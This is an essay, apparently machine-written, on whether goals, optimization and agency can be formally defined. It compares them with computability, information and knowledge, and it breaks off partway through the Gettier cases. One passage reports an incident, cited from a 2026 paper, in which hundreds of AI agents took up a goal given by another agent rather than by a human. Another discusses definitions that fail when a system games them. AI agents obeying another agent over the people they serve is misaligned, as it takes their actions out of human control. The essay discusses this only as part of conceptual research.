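# Do goals and optimization belong with mathematical or mental concepts?

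## The question, and why the choice of comparison matters

Goal, optimization and agency are terms for the way some systems bring about particular outcomes. Biologists apply them to organisms, economists to firms, engineers to control devices and AI researchers to trained programs. These fields share no definition of any of the three. The question is whether they are the kind of concept that mathematicians can eventually define precisely, or the kind for which philosophers keep proposing definitions and finding counterexamples.

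This report compares goals and optimization with four concepts that people have already tried to define. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave equivalent definitions of computability, roughly what a step-by-step procedure can work out, and almost everyone accepts them. In 1948, Claude Shannon defined a measure of information based on how improbable a message is, and engineers still use it. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and no revised definition has been generally accepted. There are good formal theories of some parts of meaning, but no agreement on what makes a word or a thought stand for one thing and not another.

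The concept of a goal is related to both mathematical and mental concepts. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes utility, a standard quantity in decision theory, as a numerical correlate of desire, which is one of the clearest examples of a mental state. The question also matters in practice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that many worries about harm from AI are about systems that pursue goals, and a researcher who wants to test for goals would like to know whether the concept has a sharp definition.

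### The basic terms, applied to a thermostat

A household thermostat set to 20°C is the usual small example in this literature, and it is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation. The thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on if the reading is below 20 and off otherwise. Anyone can recover this rule by watching the device or tracing its wiring.

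A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly it is preferred. For the thermostat, the function could be minus the distance from 20 degrees, so that a room at 20 degrees scores 0, a room at 18 scores −2 and a room at 25 scores −5. Doubling every score and adding seven would leave the preferences unchanged, so MacDermott and colleagues require a measure of goal-directedness to give the same result after such a change. A different function, which assigns 1 to any temperature within half a degree of 20 and 0 to the rest, would describe the thermostat about as well. The thermostat doesn't compute either function. The person describing it supplies the function, which is one difference between a utility function and the policy.

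A goal is the outcome that a system acts to bring about, and goal-directedness is the property of acting that way. The obvious candidate for a thermostat's goal is a room at 20 degrees, but "a sensor reading of 20" fits its ordinary behavior equally well. Only an odd situation, such as a candle under the sensor, separates the two. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder case, a hypothetical broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees, whatever happens. The paper notes that this thermostat can also be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. A useful definition of "goal" has to separate the outcomes a system steers toward from those that merely follow from what it does.

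Optimization has two senses that are easily confused. In mathematics, it means finding the input at which a function is highest or lowest. The maximum of "minus the distance from 20" is at 20, but calculating that doesn't heat a house to 20 degrees. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* is about the physical sense. It proposes the term "optimizing system" for a physical process that moves toward a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A house heated under the control of a thermostat is an example. The temperature recovers after a window has been open for ten minutes, though every such system has limits, and this one would fail if the roof were removed in January. Flint counts the house and the heating together as one system, whereas in this report "optimizer" always means the physical thing that does the steering.

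Agency is a system's capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Abel and colleagues build on an account by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors with four conditions: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in light of that goal. On a generous reading, a thermostat meets all four: its casing is the boundary, its switch is the source of its actions, its set temperature is the goal, and its response to the cold is the adaptation.

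Other authors read the case differently. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) mentions the thermostat as a standard example in the classification of agents from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, but sets aside such broad uses of "agent" as metaphorical. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for being an agent because it keeps a set temperature and only uses it for comparison. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), most people would not call it a true agent, since it cannot evaluate alternatives and only reacts. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat has goals even if it has no desires in the ordinary sense. They all know how a thermostat works, so more facts about the device would not settle the dispute, and the disagreement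 must lie in the concept. Part of the reason is that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when they discuss human behavior, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out.

### What counts as success

To formalize a concept is to replace an informal notion with a mathematical definition that people can use in proofs and apply to cases. This is one form of what Rudolf Carnap, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, called explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose. Explication need not involve mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which astronomers defined in 2006 by three conditions stated in words. The definition excluded Pluto, kept the other eight planets, and made the word much clearer.

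Carnap gave four criteria for judging the result:

- **Similarity.** The new concept should be usable in most cases where people used the old one. Carnap allowed large departures. Zoologists took whales out of the class of fish, and he counted this as an improvement. But there is a floor, which Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, illustrates by defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres: exact, simple and about something else.
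- **Exactness.** The rules for using the concept should be precise enough to connect it with the rest of a scientific theory.
- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should help people to state many general truths, which means laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic or mathematics.
- **Simplicity.** Among candidates that do well on the other three, the simplest wins.

Anyone defining a term must first choose which of its uses to define. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth covers "true sentence" but not "true friend", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes. Someone defining "goal" has to make a similar choice between, for example, what a person consciously intends and what a control system regulates. Making this choice can also reveal that seemingly rival definitions are about different things. Carnap concluded that this was true of probability,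 where some definitions described the support that evidence gives a hypothesis and others described the long-run frequency of an event.

Success is a matter of degree because each criterion is, and because the criteria conflict. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* that similarity conflicts with fruitfulness. A new concept is worth adopting because it reveals something the old one could not, so some mismatch between the two is intended. Their example is the ancient Greek idea of a deductive argument. Aristotle's definition made the idea more exact but excluded the inductions and analogies that debaters had been using. His formal system was more exact still, but covered only arguments with two premises built from four types of sentence.

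Peter Strawson, a critic of Carnap, thought that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that vague wording often created the problem. Both have a point about goals. Strawson's objection applies if somebody asks what a machine is trying to do and gets a precise number for something else. It has less force if the number can be used to predict what the machine will do next, since that was probably much of what the person wanted to know.

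Carnap held that we can ask whether an explication is satisfactory for a purpose, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, but that it makes no sense to ask whether it is correct. Several explications of the same concept may coexist. He also described a typical path from a yes-or-no concept ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a quantity (25 degrees). Work on goals has at least tried to follow the whole path, since MacDermott and colleagues propose a number for how goal-directed a system is. But a number by itself is weak evidence of success, because one can attach a number to almost anything, and temperature succeeded as a quantity because of the physics that people could then do with it.

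Some AI safety researchers want more from a definition than Carnap did. The post *Why do we care about agency for alignment* reports John Wentworth's idea of "True Names", which are mathematical definitions that still pick out the intended thing under optimization pressure, when something searches hard for ways to score well on them. "The sensor reads 20" is a fair definition of a warm room until someone has a reason to cheat and can heat the sensor with a lit match. A definition of "goal" could satisfy Carnap's criteria reasonably well but fail this test. Whether a concept "can be formalized" therefore depends on the standard, and using computability to set that standard makes it a demanding one.

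### The reference-class problem

Arguing from precedent means estimating how a new case will turn out from the record of similar ones. The group of similar cases is called the reference class, but any case belongs to many reference classes.

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn showed why the choice of comparison matters, using figures he admitted were fanciful. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics are true of groups he belongs to, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should move there. Hans Reichenbach, who named this the problem of the reference class, later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works tolerably for insurance, but it fails almost immediately for concepts. The narrowest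 class that contains "goal" contains nothing else, and whether "goal" belongs with mathematical or mental concepts is the question to be answered.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises under every major interpretation of probability, so treating the probability as a personal degree of belief, with no claim about frequencies, does not avoid it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees, and holds that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain one's beliefs. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case, and "can anyone formalize goals?" is an individual case.

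"Goal" can be grouped with at least three kinds of concept. It is used in decision theory and control engineering, where formal definitions are routine. In everyday psychology, it belongs with "belief" and "knowledge". It is also used in biology, and the essay *We are confused about agency* compares confusion about agency with confusion about life, a concept that may be complex and have many aspects without being mysterious. People who expect a formal theory of goals and people who expect none may agree on every fact about thermostats and differ only because they are comparing goals with different concepts.

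If computability and information are on the mathematical list because someone succeeded in formalizing them, then that list has a 100 percent success rate by construction, which can't be used to predict whether other concepts can be formalized. Turing began from what a human clerk does with pencil and paper, so a philosopher in 1930 might well have classed computability as a mental concept. For the comparison to be informative, the concepts have to be sorted by what they were like before anyone knew the outcome.

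### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much the choice of class matters and what kind of evidence can improve on it. The calculation uses invented counts and assumes that a concept is either formalized or not, an assumption the last few pages give reason to doubt.

Suppose that researchers formalized 8 of 10 mathematical concepts and 1 of 10 mental ones. Let w be the probability that "goal" belongs with the mathematical group. The estimated chance that someone can formalize it is then

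0.8w + 0.1(1 − w).

Someone certain that goals and optimization belong with mathematical concepts gets an estimate of 0.8, and someone certain that they belong with mental concepts gets 0.1. Giving the two groupings equal weight (w = 0.5) yields 0.45. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what w should be.

A criterion is a feature that a concept either has or lacks. Suppose that 9 of the 10 mental concepts and 5 of the 10 mathematical ones have a certain feature, and that "goal" has it too. Starting from w = 0.5, the probability that "goal" is mathematical and has the feature is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that it is mental and has the feature is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The new w is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or about 0.36, and the estimate falls to 0.35. The drop is modest, even though nearly every mental concept has the feature, because half of the mathematical concepts have it too.

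| Mental concepts with the feature | Mathematical concepts with the feature | w after finding it in "goal" | Estimated chance of formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A trait is therefore evidence only to the extent that it is more common in one group than in the other. For example, every concept on both lists was vague before someone worked on it, so the present confusion about goals should not change w, even though philosophers sometimes cite it as a sign that no formal theory is coming.

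The calculation so far uses the feature only to guess which group "goal" belongs to. The feature is more informative if it also explains why formalization failed. In the middle row of the table, 14 concepts have the feature, 5 mathematical and 9 mental. Suppose that both mathematical failures are among those 5, and that the only mental success is the one mental concept without the feature. Then people formalized only 3 of the 14, and the estimate for "goal" drops from 0.35 to about 0.21, even though the feature is as common in each group as before. We can also argue about the mechanism. Anyone who claims that the feature blocks formalization has to explain the 3 successes that have it, and we may learn more from one well-understood success than from the count.

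Combining several criteria requires care about whether they are independent. A second feature with the same counts as the first, 9 of 10 and 5 of 10, would bring w down to 0.24 and the estimate to 0.27, provided the two features are independent within each group. If they are one feature under two descriptions, the second adds nothing and w stays at 0.36. For instance, dependence on an observer and the presence of standards of success could easily overlap, since an observer may set the standard.

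## The case for placing goals and optimization with computability and information

Researchers who expect a mathematical theory of goals usually argue from history. In 1930 nobody could say exactly what a computation or an amount of information was, but by 1950 both had definitions that mathematicians and engineers relied on. Anyone hoping to do the same for goals needs to know how this happened.

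### Computability

In the early twentieth century, the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of logic is valid. He had no exact definition of a procedure, and at first he didn't need one, because mathematicians would have recognized a suitable procedure if someone had found it. But proving that no such procedure exists requires a claim about every possible procedure, and therefore an exact definition of what counts as one.

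An early candidate for a definition of computability was too narrow. In 1923, Thoralf Skolem introduced the functions now called primitive recursive, which one builds by repeating simple operations a number of times fixed in advance. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) recall in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* that this class seemed for some time to contain every function people can compute. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside the class that anyone can compute, given enough paper. Multiplication is repeated addition, exponentiation is repeated multiplication, and one can continue this series forever. Ackermann's function moves further along the series as its input grows, so it eventually overtakes every primitive recursive function. It was a counterexample much like Gettier's, and a better definition of computability followed eight years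 later.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, began with a "computer", which then meant a person who calculates, working on squared paper. He looked for limits that apply to anyone doing this work. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many some would look almost identical. The person's states of mind are finite in number for the same reason, and writing more on the paper can take the place of more complicated states. At each step the person observes a limited number of squares, changes at most one symbol, and moves attention by at most a fixed distance. The state of mind and the observed symbols together determine the next step.

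Turing argued that apparent exceptions to these limits can be divided into small steps that obey them. For example, a reader of a mathematical paper seems to jump straight to "Theorem 12", however far away it is. But to find Theorem 157767733443477, the reader has to compare the number in the reference with the number on the theorem figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

He then described a machine that does the same work, with one internal configuration for each state of mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, the machine's current state and the symbol it is scanning completely determine what it does. One simple machine adds 1 to a tally. If it reads a stroke, it moves one square to the right, and if it reads a blank, it prints a stroke and stops. If it starts at the left end of five strokes, it leaves six.

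Turing offered a replacement for "states of mind" to readers uneasy about the term. Suppose the person does one step per sitting, then goes away and forgets everything, leaving a note that explains how to continue. The note does everything the state of mind did, and it is a string of symbols like the rest. This matters for any comparison with goals because Turing started from a mental notion and showed that written symbols could replace it. Using the definition, he proved that no machine can do what Hilbert had asked for.

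Church had reached a different definition using the lambda calculus, a system that defines functions by substituting expressions into one another. Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, had defined the general recursive functions, whose values one can derive from a set of equations. All three definitions pick out the same functions, as does every later model of step-by-step computation, including modern programming languages.

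This impressive agreement doesn't prove that the definitions are right, because they could all have missed the same thing. The logician Georg Kreisel asked, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" Dershowitz and Gurevich consider Turing's analysis of the human calculator by far the strongest argument for the definitions. Gödel's change of mind supports their view. In the mid-1930s he rejected Church's proposal and was not yet convinced that his own recursive functions captured the whole idea, but Turing's analysis persuaded him. In a 1946 lecture, Gödel called computability "absolute" because its definition, unlike that of provability, doesn't depend on the choice of formal system.

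Gödel had also suggested stating the generally accepted properties of computation as axioms, and Dershowitz and Gurevich later did so with four postulates. A computation moves through a sequence of states. Each state is an ordinary mathematical structure, and the names of its elements make no difference. A fixed, finite description governs every step. Only undeniably computable operations are available at the start. Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that any function on the natural numbers computed in this way is recursive. The postulates are still informal claims about what computation is, and someone could reject one, but it is easier to judge four specific claims than whether a definition matches an intuition as a whole.

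### Information

Shannon wanted a number for how uncertain someone is about which message will arrive, given the probability of each. He set three requirements. The number should change continuously with the probabilities. If all messages are equally likely, it should grow with the number of messages. And if someone splits a choice into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the second choice counted in proportion to how often it arises. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula satisfies all three:

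H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the messages and p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

The third requirement explains why the formula has a logarithm in it. Choosing one of eight equally likely messages amounts to three successive two-way choices, so it has to count three times as much as a single two-way choice. The same requirement handles unequal probabilities. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 can be modeled as a draw from ten equally likely tickets, nine labeled "heads" and one "tails". Drawing a ticket gives log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. We can split the draw into two steps, first learning the label and then learning which ticket it was. Nine times in ten, the second step is a choice among nine tickets, which gives 3.17 bits. Otherwise the label is "tails", which identifies the ticket, so the second step gives nothing. That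 leaves 3.32 − 0.9 × 3.17, or about 0.47 bits, for learning the label, which matches the formula.

Shannon considered this derivation less important than the uses of its result. Suppose we store a long record of flips of this coin by writing 0 or 1 for each flip, which takes one digit per flip. If we instead group the flips in pairs and write 0 for two heads and 10, 110 and 111 for the other pairs, the average falls to 0.645 digits per flip. The best code for groups of three lowers it to 0.533. Shannon's coding theorem says that with long enough groups we can bring the average as close as we like to H, which is 0.469 for this coin, and that no code from which we can recover the flips has a lower average. Although the definition ignores what the messages mean, engineers accepted it because they could use it to work out when a code could not be improved further.

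### From the precedents to goals

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described how questions can move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. His main example was causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what, and clarified related ideas such as probability. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others worked out when one can infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software to do it. MIRI hoped to move questions about advanced AI along the same path.

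Nate Soares (2018), also at MIRI, called the early part of the work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", and he thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty, he had resolved the confusion by learning concepts developed by Georg Cantor and later mathematicians. Soares emphasizes that people can pass such concepts on to others. Archimedes did useful work in what is now called calculus, and Michael Faraday discovered a great deal about electromagnetism, but both relied on intuitions that were hard to pass on. Faraday's filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams until James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in three lines. On this view, no one has yet done for optimization what Maxwell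 did for electromagnetism. Soares wrote that if someone pushed him to explain the word "optimization", he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the example of vitalism, the belief that physics and chemistry could never explain living things. Lord Kelvin still endorsed it in 1903. The supplement treats intelligence as another phenomenon that seems permanently mysterious only because nobody has explained it yet. But biochemists explained how organisms work without first agreeing on what "life" means, and there is still no standard definition, so the example is not a precedent for a definition. If goals are like life in this respect, we could understand thoroughly how a system steers toward outcomes and still disagree about whether a thermostat has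 a goal.

The supplement's other example, simplicity, supports the case better. Scientists prefer simpler hypotheses, but "my neighbor is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations. Computer scientists can measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a hypothesis's predictions. Maxwell's equations need only a short program, whereas a program for the witch would have to specify how witches think and what they can do. One standard rule halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit of length, so a hypothesis 10 bits longer has to make the observations 1,024 times as probable to end up equally probable. The supplement calls these questions solved. That slightly overstates the case, since the lengths depend somewhat on the programming language and no general method can find the shortest program. But simplicity, which once looked like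 a matter of taste, now has a definition that people can use in proofs.

### Whether intelligence has simple principles

These examples are suggestive, but they provide little evidence about goals in particular. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) gathers evidence on the related question of whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special-case solutions.

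Some of their evidence for simple principles comes from theory. Some learning algorithms fit in 100 lines of Python and, with infinite computing power and ever more data, predict any source at least as well as any other computable method. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from evolution. If every mental task needed its own trick, adding more brain tissue of the same kind shouldn't help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. But brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in groups as distant as cephalopods, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it isn't very hard to evolve.

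However, the short algorithms are useless on any real computer, and nobody knew whether practical ones could be equally simple and general. Mathematicians have also proved that no learning algorithm outperforms the others across all possible worlds, so some of what we call general intelligence must be a good fit to the regularities of ours. Human communities became generally more capable both through a simple idea, the scientific method, and through a long accumulation of particular inventions such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" favored simple principles.

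Their paper also predicts that the less intelligible intelligence is, the more we should expect AI to develop gradually and from black-box technologies. The most capable systems today are large neural networks, which engineers train without knowing in detail how they work. By the paper's reasoning, this is some evidence against simple principles. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* replies that one messy mind doesn't show that all minds have to be messy, and that we understand fire even though no two logs burn alike. A companion page, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, points out that researchers have already worked out how a small network does addition. Both points show that a simple theory remains possible, but not that it is likely. Researchers also still disagree. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on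 AI Research*, describe current AI research as spread between those who treat intelligence as a single universal capacity and those who see a variety of capacities that depend on context.

Even a simple theory of intelligence might leave "goal" undefined. The 100-line algorithms predict data, and whoever uses the predictions has to supply the goal. We could have an exact account of how best to pursue a given goal and still be unable to tell which goal, if any, a particular machine has.

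### What a definition of goals might look like

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in an AI system, or to find that the system has none. Levine thinks the objection that only software's operators have goals is right for calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for AI agents, and cites a July 2026 hacking incident in which hundreds of agents took up a goal given to them by another agent, not a human.

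Decision theory has a result that resembles Shannon's. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern required that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences never run in a circle, that tiny changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals, and that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison leaves the preference unchanged. For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function, unique except for its zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

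The numbers come from the preferences. Suppose someone likes a room at 20 degrees best and a room at 10 degrees least, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. If this person is indifferent between 18 degrees for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of 20 degrees and a 30 percent chance of 10, then 18 degrees has a utility of 0.7.

In at least one part of the subject, then, a few plausible requirements lead to a single mathematical object, which is probably the best evidence for grouping goals with information. But the theorem starts from preferences over lotteries, and it doesn't specify which physical systems have preferences or how to find those preferences in their wiring.

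Levine compares this picture with another from neuroscience, called active inference, in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. A creature that assigns nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold "surprising" and acts to remove the surprise. The two pictures can be partly translated into each other. If we define an observation's utility as the logarithm of its probability under the goal distribution, then minimizing average surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. But an active inference agent also values gaining information for its own sake, while a utility maximizer values it only as a means to something else.

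The paper also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring an agent's beliefs from its behavior. Suppose a doctor wants only to cure the patient, and a hidden condition decides which of two treatments can work. Treatment A works only if the condition is present, and treatment B only if it is absent. We vary the probability that it is present, tell the doctor each time, and find that the doctor switches from B to A at 25 percent. The two treatments must look equally good at that point, so 0.25 times A's estimated cure rate equals 0.75 times B's. The doctor must therefore believe that A, when it can work, is three times as effective as B is when B can work. Richens and Everitt prove that repeating this procedure can recover an agent's whole causal model of the things that affect its utility, provided that the agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range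 of changes to its environment.

This result assumes that we know the agent's goal. Levine says that behavior alone cannot reveal both the goal and the model of the world, even in principle, unless we make further assumptions. If a drone leaves a pizza on a highway, its goal may be to put the pizza there, or its map may label the highway as the customer's address. Turing and Shannon faced no comparable obstacle, because neither had to infer the thing he was defining from its effects.

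### Kosoy's defense of a mathematical theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories for safe AI, defended the prospect of a general theory in an online debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (username ricraz). The debate began with Ngo's suspicion that people who expect such a theory are treating reasoning like momentum in physics.

Kosoy accepts that human brains are messy, since their details reflect the limits of neurons, the environments of our ancestors and accidents of evolution. But she thinks we can learn little from this about a general theory of intelligence. We expect a fairly simple account of what shapes continents can take, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all the possible ones. In the same way, a theory of intelligence would describe the space of possible minds, in which the human mind is one arbitrary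 point.

She also argues that the theory should be simple because reasoning is more fundamental than physics. We use principles of reasoning to choose physical theories, she says, so those principles should be at least as basic as the theories. Ngo replied that mathematics is much more complex than tic-tac-toe, even though we use it to analyze tic-tac-toe. This reply seems to defeat her argument. We prefer the simpler of the explanations that fit, but that does not guarantee that every important subject has a simple explanation.

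Another participant objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The ordinary way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Other methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4, but each is harder to describe than the last. Human-level intelligence could be like this, with no simple algorithm for it. Kosoy answered that probably either there is a best method that mathematicians can find and understand, or the methods get more complicated without limit and mathematicians can prove that they do. In both cases there is a theory of the problem, even if no single solution is simple. This is a better argument than the one about physics because it relies on the facts about the algorithms being simple, rather than the algorithms themselves. It assumes that the relevant facts have proofs short enough for people to find.

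Kosoy compares AI safety with cryptography to argue that such a theory could be useful. People used codes for thousands of years with almost no theory, and in the 1960s a skeptic could have called the subject too messy for one. Today cryptographers can show that many protocols are secure as long as a few well-studied conjectures are true. Ngo worries that a theory of intelligence would be more like the theory of evolution, which is true but doesn't help anyone build a better bird.

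Kosoy expects a theory that sorts agents by their general properties, much as programmers can use complexity theory to learn which problems become intractable for large inputs, but not what program to write. She doesn't expect it to predict a powerful optimizer's exact output, because that would usually require comparable optimizing power or far more computing time. She informally describes optimization as turning computational resources into utility, and doesn't claim to have the right formalism for it yet.

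### Clarity without a precise theory

Some of these arguments support weaker conclusions than others. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates several claims that people had conflated when discussing MIRI's research.

The weakest relevant claim is that we can become less confused about agency, even if we end up with an imprecise theory or no final theory at all. A stronger claim is that there is a precise theory, good enough for us to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it works. An even stronger claim is that we could use a theory to predict roughly what any agent will do, including a trained black box. Rice and Manheim compare the difference between building and predicting to the difference between "there exists" and "for all", since a builder needs the theory to cover only one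 kind of agent.

A theory counts as precise here if people can build at least two further levels of theory on top of it. Economists, for example, have tried to go from individual preferences to markets and from there to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy that helps where it is first applied but can't support further theory. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects theories of rationality to remain imprecise in this sense. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised the separate problem that a theory can be exact and still not apply to real AI systems. Abram Demski of MIRI, who works on these foundations, doubts that there is a "true" rationality or a "true" notion of intelligence to discover.

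The history of vitalism supports only the most modest claim. Cantor's work on infinity and Maxwell's equations support the stronger one, because in each case the confusion went away when the precise theory arrived. Computability is relevant to the strongest claim. Everyone agrees on what a Turing machine is, and engineers build computers with that understanding, but Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0, so an exact definition of computation did not make all computations predictable. If computability is the standard of success, it would be unfair to demand that a definition of "goal" predict the behavior of every agent.

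### The objection from hindsight

The problem with these precedents, as with the list of mathematical concepts, is that people chose them because they had succeeded. Soares lists infinity, calculus and electromagnetism, but not knowledge, meaning or beauty. The supplement's claim that science has a good record with mysteries has the same weakness, because the record includes only solved mysteries.

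The supplement does offer a test that one could apply in advance, which is whether the phenomenon is regular. Someone thousands of years ago could have guessed that fire was understandable, because it burned in many places and in much the same way each time. Intelligence shows a similar regularity, since brains that evolved to chip handaxes later designed nuclear reactors. Regularity is a good reason to think there is something to explain, but it doesn't separate the two groups very well, because concepts that have resisted definition show it too. For example, people usually agree about who knows what and what a sentence means, even in new situations.

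A better reply is to use the precedents as counterexamples. If a skeptic claims that no concept involving the mind can be formalized, one counterexample is enough, no matter how it was found or how often other attempts fail. Computability is a good candidate. Turing wrote about states of mind, and the logician Emil Post thought that identifying computability with a formal notion called for a psychological analysis of mathematical thinking. As late as 1946, Gödel described computability as an "interesting epistemological notion", which would place it beside knowledge. So the mental origin of "goal" doesn't rule out a formal definition. Nor does a failed first definition. Ackermann's counterexample to an early definition of computability was as damaging as Gettier's was to a definition of knowledge, yet computability was later formalized.

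This shows that success is possible, but it remains open whether the methods that worked before would work here. Turing found limits that apply to every human calculator and explained why each one holds. Shannon found requirements that only one formula satisfies, then proved a theorem that gave the formula a use. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did something similar for an agent whose preferences we already know. The closest thing to Turing's list for determining when a physical system has preferences or goals at all may be the four conditions for agency that Abel and colleagues use, which a thermostat meets only on a generous reading.

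## The case for placing them with knowledge and meaning

Philosophers have spent decades looking for a list of conditions for knowledge as convincing as Turing's list for computation, and they haven't found one. Attempts to say what gives words their meaning have been no more successful. People who doubt that anyone will define "goal" precisely think these failures are the precedents to learn from. Their case depends on why the attempts failed, because the same obstacles may prevent a definition of goals.

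### Knowledge

The debate centers on a definition of knowledge under which someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification requirement is meant to exclude lucky guesses. A person who is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) refuted versions of this definition of knowledge that he found in books by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. How many other philosophers had held it is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the definition's wide acceptance is something of a fiction, and its critics did the most to spell it out.

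In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realizing it. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because it is true due to coins he never counted. Such cases are much older than Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty people who see a mirage of water, walk to the spot, and happen to find real water under a rock.

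Many philosophers tried to repair the definition. Smith reasoned from a falsehood, that Jones would get the job, so one natural repair is to require that the belief not rest on any false premise. But some cases seem to involve no reasoning at all. James glances at a field and believes there is a dog in it. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by eye, while a real dog lies out of sight a few feet away. His belief is true and justified, and he didn't infer it from anything false.

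Alvin Goldman proposed that the fact has to cause the belief. This deals with James, since the hidden dog had no effect on what he saw. The simplest version fails for Henry, who is driving through a county full of facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. The barn caused his belief, but the usual verdict is that he doesn't know, because he would have believed the same of any facade. Carl Ginet thought of this case, and Goldman published it in 1976.

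Robert Nozick tried to repair the definition of knowledge by requiring that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false, a condition now called sensitivity. Saul Kripke answered with a version of the barn case in which real barns are always red and facades always green. If there were no red barn in front of Henry, he wouldn't believe there was one, so his belief that there is a red barn meets the condition. His belief that there is a barn fails it, even though he is just as lucky in both beliefs. Sensitivity also implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because such a victim would still believe he wasn't one.

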